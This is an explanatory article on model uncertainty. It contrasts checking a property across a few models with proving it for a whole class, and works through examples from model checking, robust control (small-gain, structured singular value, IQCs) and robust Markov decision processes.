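# Proving a property for a whole class of models, and checking it across a few

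## What is the difference between checking several models and proving a result for a class?

Model uncertainty is the problem that a claim can follow correctly from a mathematical model and still be false of the real system, because the model is wrong. It arises wherever people cannot just try things out. Climate scientists cannot observe the next century in advance, and engineers want to know whether an autopilot is stable before it flies. So they write a model, which is a mathematical description of the system, and derive claims about the system's behaviour from it.

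People guard against a wrong model in two main ways. One is to build several different models and check whether they all support the claim, as is common in climate science and economics. The other is to make assumptions loose enough that a great many models satisfy them, and prove the claim for all of those models. Control engineers, who design feedback systems such as autopilots, do this, as do computer scientists who verify systems that behave partly at random. Some researchers now want such proofs for advanced AI systems too. Both practices are called robustness, so they are easy to confuse, but they establish different things.

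### Models, idealizations and properties

A model represents a selected part of the world, which philosophers call its target system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* counts wooden cars in wind tunnels and laboratory mice as models, but only mathematical models allow us to prove a result for a whole class.

Almost every model contains idealizations, which are assumptions that its makers know or suspect to be false of the target. Some idealizations leave things out. A model of the solar system, for example, might track only where each planet is over time. Others add something false, as when a model of motion on an ice rink assumes there is no friction, although real ice has a little. Many models do both. The solar system model also treats the planets as ideal spheres, according to the encyclopedia. Leaving out a factor does no harm if it has no bearing on the question,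 but otherwise it amounts to falsely assuming that the factor has no effect.

A property is a precise statement that is either true or false of a model. *Introduction* (Katoen, 2007), the first lecture of a course on verifying software by model checking, gives examples such as "a response always arrives within 8 minutes". In model checking, a program goes through every state a finite model can reach and tests whether the property holds.

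In one of Katoen's examples, three small programs share a number x, which starts at 0. The first adds 1 whenever x is below 200, the second subtracts 1 whenever x is above 0, and the third resets x to 0 when it reaches 200. Model checking showed that x can fall to −1, although it looks as if x must stay between 0 and 200. When x is 200, the second program can test that x is above 0, and the third can then reset x to 0 before the second subtracts 1. A few trial runs could easily miss this, and Katoen repeats the old warning that testing can show the presence of errors but never their absence.

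The model checker covered every behaviour of only one model. Verification, Katoen writes, is "only as good as the model of the system". Katoen repairs the programs by making each test and the change that follows it a single indivisible step. If the modeller had assumed indivisible steps from the start, the checker would have found no fault, even though real programs without that protection would still have gone wrong.

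### The two claims

An ensemble is a finite collection of concrete models of the same system. A model class, or uncertainty set, is the collection of all models that satisfy some stated assumptions, and it usually has infinitely many members. Here are the two claims that people make about them:

- The property holds in M1, M2 and M3.
- The property holds in every model that satisfies assumptions A.

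Solving or running each model in turn is enough to establish the claim about M1, M2 and M3. That claim implies nothing about another model, M4, even if M4 seems intermediate between M1 and M2. The claim about assumptions A needs a proof, since nobody can work through infinitely many models one at a time. Once proved, it holds for M4 if M4 satisfies A. It is also easier to refute, because a single failing model anywhere in the class is enough.

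*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024), a survey of step-by-step probabilistic models with uncertain probabilities, treats a finite list of models as one kind of uncertainty set. On that view, an ensemble is formally a very small class, whose assumption A is "the system is M1, M2 or M3". But people who compare a few climate or economic models rarely believe that one of them is exactly right. They hope that the agreement extends to models they did not build, which a finite check does not prove.

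### A robot at a junction

In this invented example, a robot tries to cross a junction. Each attempt ends in a collision with probability p or in a successful crossing with probability q. Otherwise the robot backs off and tries again. The chance of an eventual collision must stay below 10%.

Call that chance x. On any attempt the robot collides with probability p, and with probability 1 − p − q it ends up back where it started, facing the same chance x as before. So

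x = p + (1 − p − q)x, which gives x = p/(p + q).

The number of retries drops out, and only the size of p relative to q matters. Three engineers now build three models of the robot:

| Model | p | q | Chance of an eventual collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 4.8% |
| M2 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 6.3% |
| M3 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 7.0% |

All three pass. A fourth engineer prefers to assume only that p lies somewhere between 0.01 and 0.03 and q somewhere between 0.20 and 0.40. Computer scientists call this sort of class an interval Markov chain, and the standard is strict: as *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) puts it, a strategy must hold for any system whose transitions lie within the intervals. The chance of collision rises with p and falls with q, so the worst member of the class has p = 0.03 and q = 0.20. Its chance of collision is 0.03/0.23, or 13.0%, and the class fails.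 (In a model this small the worst case is obvious. Larger ones need an algorithm to find it.)

Checking the three models did not reveal this because they all lie on a straight line along which every model passes. The requirement that p/(p + q) be below 10% is the same as requiring q to be more than nine times p, and in M1, M2 and M3, q equals 0.10 plus ten times p. The engineers could check a thousand more models on that line without finding a failure. The failures are all in one corner of the class, where the robot collides often and seldom gets across, and they take up about 7% of the rectangle of possible values.

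For larger models, finding the border between safe and unsafe values is itself a research problem. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (van de Glind, Volk and Willemse, 2026) presents a method for systems in which events occur at unknown rates. The method splits the space of possible rates into regions where the property holds and regions where it fails, up to a precision the user chooses.

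The failed check is still useful to the fourth engineer because it comes with a proof that no robot in the class collides more than 13.1% of the time, so every member would have met a requirement of 15%. The failure also doesn't show that the actual robot is dangerous, since that robot may behave exactly like M2.

### What both checks assume

The formula p/(p + q) depends on the attempts being independent, with p and q the same on every attempt whatever happened before. Suppose instead that waiting drivers lose patience, and that in M2 the probability of a collision rises from 0.02 on the first attempt to 0.06 on each later one. The chance of an eventual collision is then 0.02 + 0.68 × 0.06/0.36, or 13.3%, and M2 no longer passes. None of the three models allows for this, and neither does any of the infinitely many models in the class.

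Both checks also assume that nothing outside the model matters. In the model, the robot can only collide, cross or try again. It never loses power halfway across the road, and no car hits it while it waits at the kerb.

Every model under consideration makes assumptions like these, so comparing the models cannot reveal what effect the assumptions have. A modeller can sometimes remove one of these shared idealizations and see what changes. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by the philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice on distortions that nobody can remove without dismantling the whole model.

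The percentages in the table are therefore facts about models. In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) warn against confusing such quantities, which they call model-land quantities, with real-world ones. The warning applies equally to the proved bound of 13.1% and the 6.3% for M2.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to decide how far to trust calculations of the risk of reactor accidents. Its guidance divides the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. This division also works well for the robot.

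Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about a number in a model whose form is settled. The engineers may accept that the robot's attempts are repeated and independent but still not know p. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) gives a sensor's probability of misreading as a typical example, and notes that checking a model with unknown parameters is significantly more complex than checking one without. Intervals are a natural way to express this uncertainty when the numbers come from data. If the robot collided in 20 of 1,000 trial attempts, the best estimate of p is 0.02, but 0.018 or 0.023 would fit the trials nearly as well. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues work with intervals that come from finite data in this way in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

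Model uncertainty, in the NRC's narrower sense, is uncertainty about the form of the model, such as whether the risk stays constant from one attempt to the next or grows as drivers get impatient. Choosing a value for p doesn't settle this, because the question is which equation to use.

Scientists who vary their models to see whether a result survives call the practice robustness analysis, and they vary the form as well as the numbers. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, give the example of Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which members of two groups move around a checkerboard. The groups end up in separate neighbourhoods even when each member wants only a third of the neighbours to be of its own group. A modeller can change the size of the board, which is a matter of parameters. A change to the assumptions that drive the model, or to the whole mathematical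 framework, goes further. One result about predators and prey came originally from equations for entire populations, and later modellers obtained it again by simulating individual animals. (How much such agreement is worth is a matter of long dispute among philosophers.)

Completeness uncertainty concerns what the model leaves out. A 2007 draft of the NRC guidance mentions two kinds of omission. Analysts may know about a factor but have no agreed method for including it, as the robot's engineers might know that fog matters but not how to put it into the formula. The model may also omit phenomena that nobody has recognised.

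A question can move from one of these types to another as people learn more. Once the engineers have thought of impatient drivers, for example, they can add a parameter for impatience and put an interval around it, which turns a question about form into a question about a number. They can't do this for factors they haven't thought of.

### Coverage and conservatism

A proof for a class of models applies to the real system only if the class has coverage, which means that the real system behaves like some model in the class. The behaviour has to match only where it affects the property, so a model's pair of numbers doesn't have to describe the real junction completely. When the class has coverage, the proved property also holds for the real robot. Without coverage, the theorem is still true of the models, but the engineers have no guarantee about the robot.

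A similar condition applies to results from varied models. Houkes and colleagues imagine an outcome of Schelling's model that holds no matter how far the agents can see across the board. To claim that the outcome holds in an actual city, the modeller also needs a reason to think that the correct model of the city may be among those examined.

A larger class is more likely to include the real robot, but it also makes the property harder to prove. The fourth engineer could get a passing result by cutting the upper limit on p from 0.03 to 0.02, which lowers the worst-case chance of an eventual collision to 9.1%. But if the real robot has p = 0.025 and q = 0.21, it lies outside the smaller class, and that chance is 10.6%.

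Conservatism is the loss incurred when a guarantee must also cover models that don't describe the real system. If the robot behaves like M2, it comfortably meets the requirement, and an operator who keeps it in the garage because of the 13.0% corner gives up a useful machine to guard against behavior it doesn't have.

Some of that loss comes from combinations of values that could never occur together. Perhaps p and q differ between the three models because the engineers disagree about how boldly the robot drives, and a bolder robot both crosses and collides more often. Then a robot with the highest p and the lowest q may be impossible. An engineer who is confident of this can add the assumption that q equals 0.10 plus ten times p. The class still has infinitely many members, but its worst case is now 7.0%, and the property holds for all of them. Suilen and colleagues allow for links of this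 kind, and in one of their examples a transition probability must always be twice another. But the link is one more assumption that could be false. If rain makes the robot both slower to cross and more likely to collide, then on a wet day the real robot may have a combination of values that the engineer ruled out.

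## How can a controller be proved stable for infinitely many systems at once?

Robust control, the branch of engineering that proves results about whole classes of models, began partly as a response to fragile controllers. A controller measures a system, such as an aircraft or a water tank, and acts on it to keep it in a desired state. Engineers call this system the plant. Each action changes the next measurement, so the controller and plant form a feedback loop. The loop is stable if disturbances die out and unstable if they grow.

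Engineers use feedback partly because their models are wrong. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese's *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* lists reducing the effects of uncertainty about the plant, the system being controlled, among the main reasons for using feedback. A thermostat can hold a room at 20 °C without any model of the walls. But feedback can also cause instability. In a shower with a long pipe, the water temperature responds late to the tap. If the water is cold, you turn the tap, feel no change and turn it further, and a few seconds later the water is scalding.

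### Optimal controllers without margins

In the 1930s and 1940s, engineers such as Bode and Nyquist designed controllers with graphs, usually for plants with one input and one output, according to the lecture slides *Essentials of Robust Control* (2000). They could read two safety margins off such a graph. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the plant's response can be stronger or weaker than modelled before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is how much later the response can come before instability, in degrees of a cycle. Graphs became unwieldy for plants with many interacting inputs and outputs, and engineers turned to optimization.

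The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort, and assumes that sensors measure every variable in the model. The loop then provably stays stable if the plant responds with at least half its modelled strength, or if it lags by up to 60 degrees more than modelled, so the proof covers infinitely many plants. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compares LQR with another method on a model of an aircraft prone to rolling from side to side. Both designs had equally large stability margins at the plant's inputs, but only LQR's follow from a theorem that holds at every flight condition.

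However, sensors rarely measure every variable, so linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control adds a filter that estimates the missing ones from noisy measurements. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that controllers with this filter have no guaranteed stability margins.

Doyle's proof is a counterexample with two adjustable numbers: q, the penalty on errors, and σ, the strength of the disturbances that the designer expects. The loop is unstable if the plant's response exceeds its modelled strength by a factor of more than

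1 + 1/(df), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q).

If q and σ are both 1, the system becomes unstable when the plant is 5.6% stronger than modelled. If both are 1,000, an error of less than 0.1% makes it unstable, and no choice of q and σ allows an error of more than 6.25%. Doyle added that engineers had often raised q or σ in the hope of making a design less sensitive to errors, but in this example doing so made it more sensitive.

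The problem still matters because people now use data to learn LQG controllers. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) gives an example in which the optimal loop multiplies one component of an error by about 1 − √σ at each time step, where σ is here a parameter of the example. As σ goes to zero, this factor approaches 1, the border of instability, but the cost the controller minimizes approaches an ordinary constant, so an engineer could not detect the problem from the cost alone.

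### How a delay destabilizes a loop

A water tank is enough to show how a class proof works. Let y be the difference between the water level and its target. The level changes at whatever rate a pump adds or removes water, and the controller runs the pump at a rate of −k times y, where k is the gain. So

dy/dt = −ky,

and any error decays as e^(−kt). In this model, every positive gain gives a stable loop, and a higher gain just corrects errors faster. But suppose the measurements reach the pump up to 0.1 seconds late, and the model omits this.

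To find the highest safe gain, follow a wave around the loop. If a linear system receives a sine wave, its output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, with a different size and timing. Engineers write the tank as 1/s. At a frequency of ω radians per second, s stands for jω, where j is the square root of −1, so the tank divides the size of the wave by ω and delays it by a quarter of a cycle. (A complex number is a convenient way of recording a size and a shift together.)

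The controller's minus sign turns the wave upside down, shifting it by half a cycle. If the tank and the measurement delay together shift it by another half, the wave arrives back in step with itself, and it sustains itself if it also returns at its original size. The tank supplies a quarter cycle, and a 0.1-second delay supplies the other quarter when 0.1ω = π/2, or at about 15.7 radians per second. At that frequency, the wave returns at its original size if k/ω = 1, which means a gain k of about 15.7. The system is therefore stable for gains below this value and unstable for gains above it.

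This calculation works because we know that the missing piece is a delay. Usually engineers know much less about what their model omits.

### The small-gain condition

Robust control describes the omission by its size alone. Start with a nominal model P, the engineer's single best guess, and let the class contain every plant of the form

P(1 + WΔ).

Here Δ is an unknown but stable linear system that amplifies no wave, whatever its frequency. W is a known weight that sets the largest relative error at each frequency. If W has size 0.2 at some frequency, the real response there may differ from the nominal one by up to 20%, in any direction. Engineers call this multiplicative uncertainty. It suits unmodelled dynamics, which are behaviours that the nominal model omits, such as delays and fast vibrations. Their effect tends to grow with frequency, and W can grow with it.

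Write C for the controller and L for the product PC, which is the effect of one trip round the nominal loop before the change of sign. A wave can sustain itself when L = −1, so the border of instability is where 1 + L = 0. For a plant in the class, the same expression becomes

1 + (1 + WΔ)L = (1 + L)(1 + WΔT), where T = L/(1 + L).

Suppose the nominal loop is stable and |WT| is below 1 at every frequency. Because the nominal loop is stable, 1 + L isn't zero at any frequency. Since Δ amplifies nothing, |WΔT| is also below 1, so the second bracket can't be zero either. This means no plant in the class puts the loop on the border of instability. Shrinking the error gradually to zero turns any plant in the class into the nominal plant without the loop crossing that border. Since the nominal loop is stable, the loop with the original plant must be stable too.

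The argument does not depend on any particular Δ, so one calculation covers infinitely many plants. It is a case of the small-gain theorem, which guarantees that a loop of two stable systems is stable if their greatest amplifications multiply to less than 1, because signals then shrink on every round trip. The condition is also necessary for this class, because if |WT| reaches 1 at some frequency, a suitably timed error of the permitted size will destabilize the loop.

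T describes how closely the plant follows commands, and for tight control it should be near 1. But at frequencies where the model's relative error may exceed 100%, T has to be smaller than 1, so engineers have to give up tight control there.

The largest amplification at any frequency is called the H∞ norm, and designers can limit it while they optimize something else. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (MacMillan and McCuller, 2026) does this for LIGO, an observatory with more than 300 controllers in each detector. Optimal controllers for such instruments tend to lie close to instability, so a small change in the equipment can make the system unstable. The paper combines LQG with an H∞ condition to produce controllers that have adjustable margins and resemble those LIGO's engineers design by hand.

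### What the class proof costs

Back to the tank. A delay of τ seconds multiplies a wave by e^(−jωτ). The relative error is the distance between that number and 1, which is 2|sin(ωτ/2)| and never more than ωτ. A weight of size 0.1ω therefore covers every delay of up to 0.1 seconds. For this loop T = k/(s + k), so

|WT| = 0.1ωk/√(ω² + k²).

This rises with frequency towards 0.1k but never reaches it, so the proof permits gains up to 10. The proof is conservative, because the delay alone would permit gains up to about 15.7.

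The loss comes from plants in the class that aren't delays. For example, the class contains a plant that responds to waves of 18 radians per second about 1.5 times as strongly as the nominal tank and a quarter cycle later. With that plant, the loop is unstable at a gain of 12. A pure delay could make the response a quarter cycle later but not stronger, because it shifts waves without amplifying them.

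Some of the extra plants are worth covering, though, because an engineer who tried only delays would learn nothing about them. A pump that builds up to its commanded rate gradually, with a time constant of up to 0.1 seconds, satisfies the same bound, as do many unmeasured vibrations. But a constant delay of 0.16 seconds lies outside the class, and it makes the real loop unstable at a gain of 10.

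### Several uncertain parts

An aircraft has many uncertain parts, and combining them into one Δ loses information about each. Structured uncertainty keeps the errors separate, each with its own location and bound. The usual method is to take the uncertain parts out of the block diagram and collect them in a block-diagonal matrix Δ, which has one block for each part and zeros elsewhere. A matrix M then describes how the rest of the loop carries signals from the outputs of the uncertain parts back to their inputs. Lignon, Sinou and Jézéquel (2006) note in *Stability analysis and μ-synthesis control of brake systems* that almost any diagram fits this form.

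The structured singular value μ, which Doyle introduced in 1982, measures how close such a loop is to instability. By definition,

μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest allowed Δ for which det(I − MΔ) = 0).

The determinant is zero when a signal can go round the loop and return unchanged. A small μ means that only a large error can make the loop unstable. If every error is scaled to a size of at most 1, the loop is stable for the whole class exactly when the nominal loop is stable and μ is below 1 at every frequency.

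Here is a small example. Let M have rows (0, 4) and (0.04, 0), and let the uncertain parts be two separate actuators, A and B, which multiply their signals by unknown numbers a and b. B's output reaches A's input four times as large, and A's output reaches B's input at 0.04 times its size. A full round trip multiplies the signal by

4 × a × 0.04 × b = 0.16ab.

This equals 1 when ab = 6.25. The smallest pair of errors that satisfies this is 2.5 and 2.5, so μ is 1/2.5, or 0.4.

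Now suppose we ignore that the actuators are separate and allow any 2-by-2 matrix as Δ. The relevant measure is then the largest singular value of M, the most that M can stretch any vector. Here it is 4, so errors are safe only below 0.25. At 0.25, a leak from A's input directly into B's output can cause instability, since 4 × 0.25 = 1. If no wire or pipe connects the two actuators, this leak can't happen, and the cruder test has needlessly cut the tolerated uncertainty by a factor of ten.

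The signs of the errors can matter too. If the 0.04 becomes −0.04, two independent real errors can still destabilize the loop, for instance 2.5 and −2.5. But if a and b are the same physical quantity, such as an air density that appears twice in the diagram, the product ab is a square and can't be negative, so no real error of any size causes instability and μ is 0.

A less artificial example comes from fluid dynamics. In *Structured Input-Output Modeling and Robust Stability Analysis of Compressible Flows*, Bhattacharjee, Mushtaq and colleagues (2024) studied gas moving between two plates and represented the nonlinear terms of the flow equations as a structured uncertain block. At subsonic speeds, their analysis gave a larger estimate of the stability margin than one that ignored the structure. At a subsonic speed, it also linked the instability mainly to the gas's thermodynamic properties,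 whereas the unstructured analysis linked it to the gas's momentum as well.

### Calculating μ

Finding μ exactly means finding the smallest combination of errors that destabilizes the loop. The errors multiply one another in the determinant, so the worst value of one depends on all the rest, and an engineer can't search for them one at a time. Trying only the extreme values of n real errors would already take 2ⁿ checks, and in general the worst case needn't be at an extreme. (Kharitonov's theorem describes a special case in which a few extreme models do settle the matter.)

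The general problem is NP-hard, so a fast method that worked for every matrix would also solve many other search problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

So engineers calculate bounds instead. To get an upper bound, they rescale the signals, much as one might change units from metres to centimetres. Mushtaq, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Structured Singular Value of a Repeated Complex Full-Block Uncertainty*, give the general formula:

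μ(M) ≤ the smallest largest singular value of DMD⁻¹,

where D ranges over the rescalings that leave every allowed Δ unchanged. In the actuator example, measuring A's signals in units ten times as large turns the 4 into 0.4 and the 0.04 into 0.4. The largest singular value drops from 4 to 0.4, which is the true μ. Engineers call this D-scaling. The search for the best D is a convex optimization problem, so a computer can solve it reliably.

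Any destabilizing Δ that a search finds gives a lower bound. An upper bound below 1 proves that the loop is stable for the whole class, and a lower bound above 1 proves that some member makes it unstable. Otherwise, the calculation is inconclusive.

The upper bound isn't always exact, but Colombino and Smith (2015) proved in *A Convex Characterization of Robust Stability* that it equals μ for the usual block structures whenever M has no negative entries, as in the actuator example. They also found a class of systems for which checking frequency zero is enough. For other systems, engineers have to repeat the calculation across the whole range of frequencies.

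### An aircraft and a drone

Adams, Dahdah and Forbes (2025), in *dkpy*, present free software for these calculations and try it on a model of an aircraft turning and rolling. The uncertainty is in the actuators that move the rudder and ailerons. They generated 40 imperfect actuator models and fitted a weight W large enough to cover all of them, which turned a finite list of models into an infinite class. They then used the software to design a controller by alternately improving the controller with D fixed and improving D with the controller fixed.

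After three rounds, the peak value of μ was 0.982, so the design passed by less than 2%. The test covered performance as well as stability, because a performance requirement can be treated as one more, fictitious, uncertain block. Adams and colleagues checked 100 frequencies, so they could in principle have missed a narrow peak between two of them. The 40 actuators were simulated, so the result doesn't show that the class would contain the actuators of a real aircraft.

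A drone gave a more mixed result. Cai and Lovera (2025), in *Gain-Scheduled Passive Fault-Tolerant Control Design for Dual-System UAV Transition Flight*, designed controllers for a drone that takes off on eight vertical rotors and then flies on wings. They wanted it to stay stable even if faults removed up to 60% of its control power. They chose six airspeeds from hover to 13 metres per second and built a class around each, to cover both the faults and the nearby airspeeds. These are their values of μ for stability:

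| Airspeed (m/s) | Roll | Pitch | Yaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 2.75 | 3.57 |
| 1 | 0.872 | 1.963 | 0.306 |
| 4 | 0.758 | 0.93 | 0.898 |
| 7 | 0.731 | 0.977 | 0.134 |
| 10 | 0.690 | 0.686 | 0.523 |
| 13 | 0.639 | 0.69 | 0.859 |

At 4 metres per second and above, every μ value is below 1, so the loops are stable for the whole class. In hover, the pitch and yaw tests fail badly. A μ of 3.57 means the guarantee covers errors only up to about 28% of the size Cai and Lovera wanted to allow.

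They reply that a pilot could easily take over if the drone became unstable at such low speeds. That may be true, but none of their simulations includes a pilot. They simulated two sets of partial failures, and the drone returned to steady flight both times. But the failures began two seconds after the drone started to accelerate, so the simulations provide little evidence about a failure in hover, which the proof does not cover.

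### Errors that change over time

The μ test in these examples assumes that each uncertain part is linear and behaves the same way over time. But Cai and Lovera's simulated drone accelerated from hover to 13 metres per second in about seven seconds, and its response changed throughout.

The water tank shows why this can matter. With a gain of 15, every constant delay of up to 0.1 seconds is harmless, because the gain is below the limit of 15.7. But suppose the measurements travel over an unreliable network, and the network stalls when the level is 1 cm too high. The pump keeps responding to that old reading for 0.1 seconds, and the level falls by 1.5 cm, to 0.5 cm below the target. Readings then resume, but 0.1 seconds late. For the next 0.067 seconds they still show the water above its target, so the pump lowers the level further, to 1 cm too low. If the network catches up at that moment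 and immediately stalls again, the same thing happens in reverse. If this pattern keeps repeating, the water level goes up and down forever, even though the delay never exceeds 0.1 seconds.

Integral quadratic constraints extend the class proof to cases like this. Instead of bounding an uncertain part at each frequency, the engineer writes down an inequality that its input and output must satisfy when added up over all time. In the tank, let e be the present level minus the delayed reading. That is just how much the level has changed during the delay, so e can't be large unless the level has been moving quickly. More precisely,

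∫ e² dt ≤ 0.1² ∫ (dy/dt)² dt.

This holds for every delay of up to 0.1 seconds, however it varies. The rest of the loop turns e back into dy/dt and amplifies it by at most k. One trip around the loop therefore multiplies the signal by at most 0.1k, so the loop is stable for every gain k below 10.

So the gain limit of 10 from the earlier proof also holds for delays that change over time. This makes the limit seem less conservative, because a gain of 15 can't be proved stable for all such delays.

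Other constraints describe nonlinear parts. A pump has a maximum rate, for example, so the rate it delivers, w, always lies between zero and the commanded rate, v. This means that w(v − w) is never negative, and neither is its integral. In the general form, the engineer chooses a matrix Π, which may vary with frequency, and shows that

∫ (v, w)* Π (v, w) dω ≥ 0

for every input v and output w that the uncertain part can produce, where v and w now stand for the signals broken down by frequency and the star marks the conjugate transpose. Under some technical conditions, the loop is stable if the rest of it satisfies the strictly opposite inequality at every frequency. Engineers can combine constraints for several parts and let a computer search for a combination that completes the proof, as it does in D-scaling. They still pay for the simplicity of the description. The pump's inequality, for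 instance, also holds for a pump whose strength fades in and out at random, so the proof has to cover that pump as well.

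## How is the risk of failure bounded when the probabilities themselves are uncertain?

A stability proof shows that disturbances die out. But many systems behave partly at random, and people usually want to know how likely those systems are to fail. Computer scientists study this with Markov models, and the model of the robot at the junction is a small example.

A Markov chain is a set of states together with the probabilities of moving from each state to the next, which depend only on the current state. The robot's chain has three states: at the kerb, across, and collided. From the kerb, an attempt leads to a collision with probability p, to the other side with probability q, and otherwise back to the kerb. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds actions, so the probabilities also depend on what the robot does. For example, if the robot could take a detour instead of crossing, it would have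 two actions at the kerb. A strategy, or policy, is a rule for picking actions.

### Sets of probabilities

An ordinary MDP needs an exact probability P(s, a, s′) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. A robust MDP has a whole set of functions P instead, and a guarantee has to hold for every P in the set. Suilen and colleagues describe several ways to specify the set:

- In an interval MDP, every transition probability has a lower and an upper bound. The set contains every P that respects the bounds and whose probabilities add up to 1 for each state and action.
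- In an L₁-MDP, each state and action has a best-guess distribution and a limit on the total error, which is the sum of the errors in the individual probabilities.
- In a parametric MDP, the probabilities are formulas that can share unknown numbers, so the same wind speed might appear in several of them.
- In a multi-environment MDP, the set is a finite list of functions, one for each environment.

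Interval and parametric Markov chains are interval and parametric Markov decision processes without a choice of actions. For each state and action, the intervals define a closed, convex set of distributions, which statisticians call a credal set.

The bound on the risk depends on how the uncertainty is described. With intervals of 0.01 to 0.03 for p and 0.20 to 0.40 for q, the worst robot eventually collides with probability 13.0%. Suppose the engineers instead take M2 as their best guess, with p = 0.02 and q = 0.30, and allow a total error of 0.02. This error can move at most 0.01 of probability from one outcome to another. In the worst case, that 0.01 moves from successful crossings to collisions, which gives p = 0.03, q = 0.29 and a 9.4% chance of an eventual collision.

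### Robust value iteration

The usual algorithm for an ordinary MDP is value iteration, which looks one more step ahead on each round. Robust value iteration does the same but uses the worst permitted probabilities. If V(s) is the current estimate of the chance of a collision from state s, the next estimate is

V′(s) = min over actions a of [max over P in the set of Σ P(s, a, s′)V(s′)].

The maximum gives the largest risk that the set allows for each action, and the robot picks the action for which that risk is smallest. V starts at 1 for the collided state and 0 everywhere else.

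For intervals, a simple procedure finds the maximum. The bounds on p and q imply that the robot returns to the kerb with a probability between 0.57 and 0.79. Start with every outcome at its lower bound: 0.01 for a collision, 0.57 for the kerb and 0.20 for a crossing. That leaves 0.22 to hand out, and the most dangerous outcomes get it first. The collision takes 0.02 and reaches its upper bound of 0.03. The remaining 0.20 goes to the kerb, which rises to 0.77, and the crossing stays at 0.20. So, for the robot at the kerb,

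V′ = 0.03 + 0.77V.

After n rounds, V is the worst-case chance of a collision within n attempts. Starting from zero, it takes the values 0.030, 0.053, 0.071 and so on, and converges to 0.03/0.23, or 0.130. It first exceeds 0.10 on the sixth round, so an engineer checking only whether the class meets the 10% requirement can stop there.

This procedure matters more in larger models, where nobody could try every extreme distribution. Bahmani and colleagues describe a family of cases in which the number of extreme distributions grows exponentially. By their formula, a single action with 21 possible next states can have nearly 3.9 million, but the procedure only has to sort the 21 states.

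Proving that a class passes takes more care than proving that it fails. If V has risen to 0.09 after a hundred rounds, its limit might still be above 0.10. Bahmani and colleagues, who calculate a guaranteed chance of success, therefore also run the calculation downwards from 1 and wait for the two values to meet. In one small example the values never meet, because the upper one stays at 1 while the lower one settles at 0.1. Multiplying the upper value by a factor slightly below 1 on every round fixes this. The result may then understate the guaranteed chance of success, but users can make the error as small as they like.

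The worst case can also change what the robot should do. Suppose the detour carries a known 8% risk of collision. If the robot behaves like M2, it should cross directly, because crossing carries a 6.3% risk. A strategy robust over the intervals takes the detour, because crossing could carry a 13.0% risk.

### Who chooses the probabilities?

Researchers often picture a robust MDP as a game between the decision-maker and an imaginary opponent called nature, who picks the probabilities. Under static uncertainty, nature picks once for each state and action, which fits a robot whose p and q are fixed but unknown. Under dynamic uncertainty, nature may pick again at every step.

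For the chance of reaching a state in an interval Markov chain, the two versions give the same worst case. In the robot example, the worst case is p = 0.03 and q = 0.20 on every attempt, so letting the values change between attempts doesn't increase the risk. The bound of 13.0% therefore also covers a robot whose chances change from one attempt to the next, perhaps because drivers lose patience, as long as p and q stay inside their intervals. In control engineering, though, variation can make the worst case worse. In the water tank, a varying delay could prevent the level from settling even though it settled under every constant delay of the same size.

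The equivalence depends on the assumption of rectangularity, which means that the uncertainty at one state is independent of the uncertainty at another. In the strictest form, the uncertainty set is a product of separate sets, one for each state and action. Rectangularity also allows robust value iteration to look for the worst probabilities one state at a time.

A river shows what the assumption can cost. In an example from *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, two companies can each treat their wastewater or discharge it untreated. If only one treats it and the water quality is normal, the quality becomes high with probability 0.5 + x and otherwise becomes low. If the quality is already high, it stays high with probability 0.75 − x. The number x is unknown, but it is the same in both formulas and lies between 0 and 0.25. Starting from normal quality, the chance that the quality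 is high after two steps is

(0.5 + x)(0.75 − x),

which is never below 0.375. A rectangular model would allow a different x in each state. Nature could then choose x = 0 for the first step and x = 0.25 for the second, and the guarantee would fall to 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If x really can change between the steps, 0.25 is the right answer. If it can't, a third of the guarantee has gone for nothing.

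Intervals can also lose a link between probabilities at the same state. Suppose a tailwind of strength w, between 0 and 1, makes the robot both cross and collide more often:

p = 0.01 + 0.02w and q = 0.20 + 0.20w.

These formulas keep q = 0.10 + 10p, as in M1, M2 and M3, so the chance of an eventual collision again peaks at 7.0%, here in the strongest wind. The parametric class therefore meets the 10% requirement that the interval class fails.

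The wind model is still technically rectangular, because the robot makes every attempt from the same state. Robust value iteration works on it if it uses the formulas for p and q instead of the intervals. The worst wind is w = 1 on every round, which gives V′ = 0.03 + 0.57V and a limit of 7.0%. On a longer route, the same wind would affect several junctions, and a rectangular model would also lose the link between them.

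Modellers accept these losses because rectangularity makes the computation easier. Suilen and colleagues summarize results for discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less. If the set is convex and rectangular, a computer can find the worst-case value of a given strategy in polynomial time. Without rectangularity, the problem is NP-hard even for convex sets.

The expected reward can also depend on whether nature sees the decision-maker's action before choosing the probabilities. Suilen and colleagues give an example in which two actions depend in opposite ways on the same unknown number, which lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature sees the action first, it picks 0.9 against one action and 0.1 against the other, and the expected reward is 55. If nature must choose without seeing the action, its best choice is 0.5, and the expected reward is 75. Papers on robust MDPs often leave this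 assumption unstated.

### Formulas for the risk

Parametric model checking keeps the link between probabilities by solving the model's equations with the unknown numbers left in as symbols. For the robot in the wind, this gives

x = (1 + 2w)/(21 + 22w).

A quotient of two polynomials like this is called a rational function. The requirement that x be below 0.10 becomes 1 + 2w < 2.1 + 2.2w. This inequality is true for every w from 0 to 1, which proves the requirement for all the permitted winds at once.

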